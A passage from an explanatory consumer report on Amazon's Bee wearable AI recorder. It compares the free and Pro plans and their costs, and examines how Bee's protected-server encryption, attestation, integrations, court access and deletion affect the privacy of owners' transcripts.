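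The same access lets software alter Bee's memory. Bee shows how a program can edit a fact and mark it as confirmed, and the documentation describes no separate approval for each change. If an AI agent misread an email and stored "allergic to peanuts" as a confirmed fact, other agents would treat it as verified by the owner.

Bee also connects with one command to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and to the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to data. The connecting program runs on the owner's computer, but Claude normally runs on remote servers, so any conversation it processes leaves the machine. Bee's advertised claim that "data stays on your machine" is therefore too strong in this case.

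Another tool starts a small server on the owner's computer so that local programs can request Bee data. The server doesn't require a password, so while it runs, other software on the same computer may be able to read the owner's conversations. Bee warns owners never to expose the server to the public internet.

### What is free and what needs Bee Pro

The table shows the plans for people who buy a new device.

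| Feature | Free | Bee Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Yes | Yes |
| Conversation summaries | 14 days | Unlimited |
| Recaps | 14 days | Yes |
| Transcripts | No | Yes |
| Suggested to-dos | No | Yes |
| Chat assistant | No | Yes |
| Templates and daily memories | No | Yes |
| Links to other services | No | Yes |
| Desktop app | No | Yes |
| AI models | Standard | Better |
| Developer interface | Not stated | Not stated |

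Press reports mostly agree on which features are free and which are paid. Rao lists 14 days of memory, recaps and summaries as free. EconoTimes and Shukla both report that suggested to-dos require payment. Rao wrote that the desktop app "seems" to be for subscribers only, and Bee confirms this in its notice to Pioneer owners.

Sources describe the paid memory differently. Rao writes of "unlimited recent conversation summaries", while Telecompaper's *Amazon launches new Bee personal AI devices with Pro subscription* (2026) lists "unlimited conversation storage". Shukla gives the clearest description, which is unlimited memory instead of 14 days. Rao's "recent" is probably loose wording, since an age limit would defeat the purpose of paying.

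The free plan's 14-day limit on summaries removes much of Bee's value as a memory aid. The summary of the Monday conversation with Priya would last until about November 16, which is long enough for a meeting on November 6 but not for a promise due at the end of the month. The free plan also lacks the chat assistant, so an owner who forgets the meeting time has to look for the right summary.

It is unclear whether Bee deletes notes after 14 days or only hides them. This matters most to someone who cancels after subscribing for a year, who would be safer exporting their notes first. Bee's command-line tool can export notes, and Bee doesn't list a subscription among the tool's requirements. If the tool works on the free plan, an owner could export all their notes every two weeks and keep them indefinitely.

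Shukla reported that subscribers also get better AI models. New owners get a free month of Bee Pro, so their summaries could get worse when it ends. Siegler's favorable trial of Frontier lasted ten days at most, so he was probably using the paid service. A buyer who doesn't intend to subscribe can better judge the free plan's summaries in the second month.

### What the subscription costs

Bee Pro costs $11.99 a month or $99.99 a year. EconoTimes reported that Bee says subscription revenue helps pay for the AI services behind the paid features. That is plausible, because customers pay for the device only once, but running language models on hours of conversation is an ongoing expense.

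With one free month, a monthly subscriber pays 11 × $11.99 = $131.89 in the first year. The totals below include the device but not sales tax.

| | Frontier | Eclipse | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device only | $74.99 | $99.99 | $174.98 |
| First year, monthly plan | $206.88 | $231.88 | $306.87 |
| First year, annual plan after the free month | $174.98 | $199.98 | $274.97 |
| First two years, monthly plan | $350.76 | $375.76 | $450.75 |

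On the monthly plan, the first year of Bee Pro costs more than either device. By the end of the second year, a Frontier owner has spent almost four times as much on Bee Pro as on the wristband. One subscription covers both devices, so a Frontier owner who adds Eclipse pays only for the device.

The annual plan saves $43.89 over 12 paid months compared with the monthly plan. It becomes cheaper in the ninth month, when a monthly subscriber will have paid $107.91. Someone who isn't sure they will still use Bee by then is better off paying monthly.

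Older reports give a different price. The Independent's *This AI wristband will listen to everything you say* reported a $19 monthly subscription for the Pioneer, but Bee told Pioneer buyers that a subscription would come "in the future", so $19 was probably a planned price that Bee never charged.

### Terms for Pioneer owners

People who bought a Pioneer before October 15, 2026 keep "the same feature set you have always had, for free", according to Bee, and need Bee Pro only for newer features. An older version of Bee's product page describes suggested to-dos and the chat assistant as core features, along with summaries. If those count as part of the old feature set, these owners of the $49.99 Pioneer get for free what owners of the $74.99 Frontier need a subscription to use. Bee originally planned to charge for extras such as advanced search and specialized agents.

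The links are harder to classify. By January 2026, Actions already connected Bee to email and calendars, and the app could use HealthKit readings, so Pioneer owners should keep these links. The Alexa+ and Amazon.com links are new and should require Bee Pro. "Always had" is an awkward description of features that Bee added after many people had bought the device, but if Bee applied the phrase strictly, owners would lose features they were already using, which would contradict its assurance that "nothing changes for you".

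Bee's notice also doesn't cover whether someone who replaces a Pioneer with a Frontier keeps the free features, which might be tied to either the account or the old device. Losing them could cost the owner $143.88 a year, so it makes sense to ask Bee before giving the Pioneer away.

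## Who can read the transcripts

In January 2026, Amazon claimed that nobody except the customer, "not even Amazon or Bee", can read a customer's transcripts and summaries unless the customer shares them. Bee now makes a broader promise on its website that Amazon can't access "your data", which should also cover stored memories and to-dos.

Neither promise clearly covers information about how people use the device. Amazon's *Privacy Notice* (2026), which Bee also publishes on its site, lists a device's location and the times when it is in use among the information Amazon collects automatically. Amazon might therefore know that an owner had Bee on for an hour at a cancer clinic without being able to read the conversation. The notice covers all of Amazon's services, so it is unclear how much of this information Amazon collects from Bee.

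Amazon has a poor record with private recordings. BGR's *Amazon's AI 'Bee' Gadget Sounds Like A Privacy Nightmare* cites two US government cases from 2023. Amazon paid $25 million for keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely, and $5.8 million after employees and contractors had access to video from customers' Ring cameras. After that, a rule against staff reading transcripts would not reassure everyone, so Bee's engineers tried to make it technically impossible for staff to read them.

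### How Bee differs from an encrypted messaging app

"Only you can read it" sounds like a description of end-to-end encryption, which Signal and WhatsApp use. The sender's phone scrambles a message and only the recipient's phone can unscramble it, so the servers that carry the message can't read it.

Bee's servers need the transcripts in readable form to summarize them. Schneier explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that a server can store and deliver encrypted data without decrypting it, but needs readable data for search or analysis. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data exist, but they take a lot of computing power. Bee could avoid servers by running its models on the phone, but it does most of its processing remotely.

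Bee instead relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a server. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, such an environment encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. An administrator who copied the memory would get scrambled data. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) describes a similar system that Meta built for WhatsApp, in which neither the server's operating system nor Meta's administrators should be able to read the data inside.

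Software on Bee's protected servers, called Bee Private Compute, reads every conversation that an owner captures. Amazon says that no one at the company can read these conversations.

### How the key travels

The fullest public account of the design comes from Korshakov's talk, which predates Frontier and Eclipse. Each owner has an encryption key, a secret number that unlocks their data, and the system handles it in five steps:

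1. The owner's phone stores the key. Bee keeps no permanent copy.
2. The phone checks the server's software by attestation, and checks that the same software appears in a public log.
3. If both checks succeed, the phone sends the key to Bee's main service, which copies it to selected servers.
4. Bee's own AI models process the readable text inside the protected environment, so Bee doesn't have to send it to an outside AI company.
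5. The servers delete the key from memory after seven days.

Attestation is a cryptographic check that a server is running exactly the software it should be. Typically, the server's hardware computes a fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character, and signs it with a secret that the hardware's manufacturer controls. The phone can verify the signature and look for the fingerprint in Sigstore, the public record of software releases that Bee uses. Sigstore's design makes it hard for anyone to change an old entry unnoticed.

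Suppose an Amazon employee starts a server with a modified version of Bee's software that saves every transcript to a file. The modified version has a different fingerprint, which isn't in the log, so the phone doesn't send the key and the employee gets only encrypted data.

Attestation would not help if the approved version had the same fault. If that version had a bug that wrote conversations to an error report, its fingerprint would still match and the phone would still send the key.

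Bee limits the damage from a break-in by keeping decryption keys off the servers that run its AI models. These servers still handle readable text, so an intruder on one of them might see the conversations it was processing at that moment, but couldn't decrypt a year of stored transcripts without the keys.

### A phone that is offline for eight days

An owner switches off their phone at noon on November 2, 2026, just after the servers receive the key, and goes hiking until noon on November 10.

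For the first seven days, Bee can keep working with data it already has and any linked services. If Priya emails on Thursday to ask about the budget, Bee could prepare a follow-up. The key expires at noon on Monday, November 9, and Bee has to stop, even if halfway through a task. An email that arrives that evening has to wait until Tuesday, when the phone comes back on, checks the servers again and sends them the key. The stored transcripts should be intact because the phone still has the key that unlocks them.

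Korshakov said a 24-hour limit would interrupt useful work because people sometimes don't open their phone for a day. This suggests that each new connection restarts the seven days, though this isn't clear from the talk. If so, the servers hold a daily user's key almost all the time, and the limit mainly protects people who have stopped using Bee, because a break-in a week after their last connection would yield nothing readable.

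Bee's phrase "encryption that only you control" slightly overstates the owner's control. The owner's phone controls which servers get the key, but those servers can then use it for up to a week without further authorization from the phone.

### Who approves new software

A server software update from Bee's engineers could contain code that leaks transcripts. Korshakov said that one or more separate teams at Amazon control the public log and have to sign each release. Bee builds their signing keys into its apps and servers, so a release without the right signature shouldn't work. Senior employees also have to approve changes.

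This approval is slow, so Bee splits a release into a base image and a manifest. The base image contains the common software and the tools that measure everything else. The manifest lists exactly what a particular server will run, and it goes into the log.

The arrangement is a good defense against one dishonest engineer, who would have to persuade or deceive another team and leave a permanent public record. Korshakov called a secret change "virtually impossible" at a company of Amazon's size. That claim is less convincing if Amazon's leadership orders the change, because both teams work for the company. The log would still show that something had changed, but a fingerprint doesn't reveal what the new software does.

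The phone app is another possible weak point because it holds the key and the signatures to trust. A malicious update could copy the key before any server check. It is unclear whether the separate team must also approve app updates.

### What an outsider can verify

Korshakov said that anyone can look up Bee's software in the Sigstore log, and that Bee would publish the details of its attestation method "at some point". Bee does not appear to have published a full technical account by early December 2026. Without one, an outsider may find the software's entry in the log but can't easily tell what the software does or whether it runs on the server that handles their conversations.

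According to Korshakov, Bee can give professional auditors any software image it has ever deployed, so they can trace a past mistake, but it doesn't make these images public. Bee wrote about 20,000 lines of the code itself, mostly for attestation, in a language that prevents some common memory errors. At 200 lines an hour, one auditor could read those lines in 100 hours. The rest of the code comes from widely used software, which is sensible, but a flaw there could also expose transcripts.

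The Trail of Bits assessment that Amazon commissioned is better evidence than Amazon's claims alone. But the firm advised auditing the integrations and the agent's sandbox later, which suggests that the parts most likely to send data elsewhere still need close examination.

*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Trail of Bits' report on its audit of another system, describes several flaws that undermined WhatsApp's privacy before launch, all of which Meta fixed. The firm warned that any input missing from the fingerprint can become a vulnerability. For example, a server might run approved software but load an unchecked settings file that makes it send error reports, including conversations, to an outside address.

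Other companies let outsiders check more. Kerner (2026) reported in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the Canadian AI company Cohere gives customers an attestation report with every answer and plans to publish the code that runs its models. Bee could do the same without revealing any customer's data.

Meanwhile, an owner could run a rough test with two phones:

1. Capture a harmless conversation with Bee on the first phone, and don't connect any other device or service.
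2. Switch that phone off for more than seven days.
3. Sign in to Bee on a second phone that uses a different Apple or Google account.

If the old transcript appears, something other than the first phone can unlock it, which would contradict Korshakov's description. If it doesn't, the result fits the description but doesn't prove it, since Bee could hold a key that the app never uses.

### What leaves the protected servers

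Amazon's promise doesn't cover data that customers choose to share, and linking a service probably counts as sharing. Neither Amazon nor Bee lists exactly what each link sends, so the table shows the minimum data each link needs to work.

| Route | What has to leave | Who might then read it |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa+ | The note or to-do that the owner asks for | Amazon |
| Gmail or Outlook | Drafts, emails and invitations | Google or Microsoft, and any recipients |
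| Amazon.com | Enough information to choose a product | Amazon |
| An outside AI agent | Whatever the agent requests | The company that runs the agent |
| Exported files | Everything the owner exports | Anyone with access to the computer |

Amazon also keeps separate records of requests to Alexa. According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, the company links voice recordings and transcripts of these requests to customers' Amazon accounts, and customers can review and delete them. If an owner asks, "What did my doctor tell me about the biopsy?", the question alone reveals private medical information. It is unclear whether Amazon also saves Alexa's answer.

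The shopping link can reveal private information even if no transcript leaves the protected servers. If an owner talks about a diabetes diagnosis and Amazon's homepage then recommends a glucose meter, the store has received a strong hint about the owner's health. Bee could reduce the risk by choosing products inside those servers and sending only their names, but the name of a glucose meter would still suggest diabetes.

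An email draft can include private details from a conversation. For example, Bee might draft an email telling Priya that the budget is late because the owner's son is in the hospital. Once the draft is in Gmail, Google's privacy terms and security apply to it. Deleting the conversation in Bee wouldn't delete the draft.

Exporting is the simplest way for transcripts to leave Bee, because its command-line tool saves them as readable files on the owner's computer. An owner who backs up that computer to an ordinary cloud service may be uploading a year of conversations without realizing it.

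An AI agent can also leak data it has permission to use, which encryption doesn't prevent. Korshakov proposes keeping the agent in a sandbox and denying it any ability that could do harm, much as the brain can't decide to stop the heart. Requests to change anything outside the sandbox should go through an intermediary. This is a good principle, but an agent that can send email needs at least one way to send data out of the sandbox.

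### Court orders and seized phones

Amazon says in its privacy notice that it releases personal information when it believes doing so is appropriate to comply with the law. If Bee works as Korshakov describes, Amazon could respond to a court order with account details, usage records, Alexa requests and whatever else it can read. It could also hand over encrypted transcripts, which would be unreadable without the key. Bee should have no audio to hand over.

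In *Cold TAKE*, an article about Amazon's Ring cameras, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, discussed the same connection between company access and police access. Ring's new encryption is supposed to reduce how much video Amazon, and so potentially the police, can access, but they thought it fell far short of the privacy that customers should demand.

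A court might go further and order Amazon to change Bee's software so that it copies a suspect's key. The separate signing team could make such a change harder to hide, but it couldn't overrule a judge. US law is unsettled on whether courts can order this kind of change. In 2016, the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write software that would help unlock an iPhone, but it dropped the case after finding another way to unlock the phone, so no higher court ruled on the question.

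Transcripts are easier to get from the owner. In a divorce or a dispute with an employer, the other side could ask a court to make the owner hand over relevant transcripts, just as it could ask for emails. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the owner can read them. Deleting them once a lawsuit is likely could make the owner's position worse.

Investigators would learn even more from a seized phone if they could unlock it, because the Bee app would show them the notes. Schneier (2026) described in *Using Device Linking to Eavesdrop on WhatsApp and Signal* how Germany's customs office linked its own computer to suspects' messaging accounts, in some cases after getting hold of their phones, and received messages without breaking the encryption. Bee's Developer Mode might allow something similar, since it lets a computer export an owner's conversations. A strong passcode therefore protects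 the transcripts from a thief or a curious relative more than any safeguard on Amazon's servers does.

Bystanders have less control over the transcripts than the owner does. The consent prompt goes to the owner, as Bishop reported, and the owner also holds the key. A friend whose medical history is in the owner's transcripts can't read or delete them, and has to rely on the owner's judgment and passcode.

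### Deleting data and losing the phone

Amazon says customers can delete their personal data, including transcripts and summaries, at any time. BGR reported that they can also delete their whole account in the app's settings. Removing the app from the phone may not delete anything on the servers.

It is unclear how long deleted data stays in backups. An encrypted backup copy becomes unreadable once every copy of its key is gone, but deleting one conversation presumably leaves the key in place, since the owner still needs it to read the others.

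The owner has to delete copies stored elsewhere separately. Someone who wants to erase the conversation about the biopsy may have to delete the transcript, any stored memory based on it, the question in Alexa's history, an email draft and an exported file. If the owner has already sent the email, they can't delete the recipient's copy.

If the only permanent copy of the key is on the phone, an owner who loses the phone also loses access to every transcript on the servers. Ring lets its camera customers store a key in Apple's or Google's cloud backup and restore it on a new phone (Ring, 2026). Korshakov didn't mention a recovery method for Bee. A backup would let owners recover their notes, but someone who broke into the backup account might be able to use the key. Owners who depend on their notes may want to find out how recovery works before they need it, or keep an export somewhere safe.

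### Objections to protected hardware

The EFF is skeptical that protected servers can match the privacy of end-to-end encryption. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, which is about messaging apps rather than Bee, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) argue that end-to-end encryption helps provide a mathematical guarantee that the company can't read messages. They argue that AI features make that guarantee less clear when they send the text to a server. They are less concerned about AI that runs entirely on the device.

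Another critic, dkg, argues in *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix* that such systems have shaky foundations, especially when the possible adversary is as powerful as the company operating them. That argument was about Meta, but it applies at least as well to Amazon. Schneier explains that protected hardware separates the company that runs a chip from the one that secures it. For example, the password manager 1Password uses Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, so Amazon supplies the protected hardware and 1Password stores its data there.

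With Bee, Amazon could both run the servers and make the hardware that performs the attestation. Korshakov said that Bee runs on ordinary EC2 servers, which Amazon rents out, but didn't name the attestation hardware. If Amazon makes it, owners have to trust Amazon to vouch for a system that is supposed to keep Amazon out. If AMD or Intel makes it, Amazon would find the proof harder to fake. Korshakov acknowledged that the guarantees Amazon gives its cloud customers were no longer enough once Bee became part of Amazon. Naming the hardware would be a useful first step toward answering this objection.

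Attestation may also have a flaw. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) described research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on an attack in which a user's device checks a genuine server but sends its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the check to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Bee uses a related approach, putting its attestation documents in the certificate that identifies the server, but there is no evidence that anyone has attacked Bee this way.

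Bee's encryption also has to stay secure for as long as the transcripts are sensitive. After new findings about encryption algorithms, *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy, 2026) called for an urgent move to better algorithms that already exist. Korshakov didn't name the algorithms that Bee uses. An attacker could copy encrypted transcripts today and keep them until someone found a way to decrypt them, so Bee should say whether it needs to switch. Owners can help by installing updates promptly.

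Despite these objections, Bee's design protects transcripts better than an ordinary cloud service would. Unmitigated Risk (2026), a security blog, lists serious and growing problems with protected hardware but still supports the technology. It cites Signal, which uses such hardware to hide from its own servers who is contacting whom, and Apple, which publishes every version of its private AI server software in a public log. An employee with the right password may be able to read a customer's notes on an ordinary server, but under Bee's design that employee would need to find a flaw or get a malicious release approved. Similar protection for Ring's videos would probably have kept many of the employees and contractors in the 2023 case from watching them.

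The EFF's objection is also stronger for messaging than for Bee. A messaging app works even if its servers can't read anything, so adding server-based AI gives up some privacy users already had. Bee has always needed to process speech somewhere, and protected servers are an improvement on ordinary ones. That defense will weaken as phones become able to run better models. If the on-device models Bee has tested become good enough to write the summaries, it will be harder to justify sending conversations to Amazon at all.
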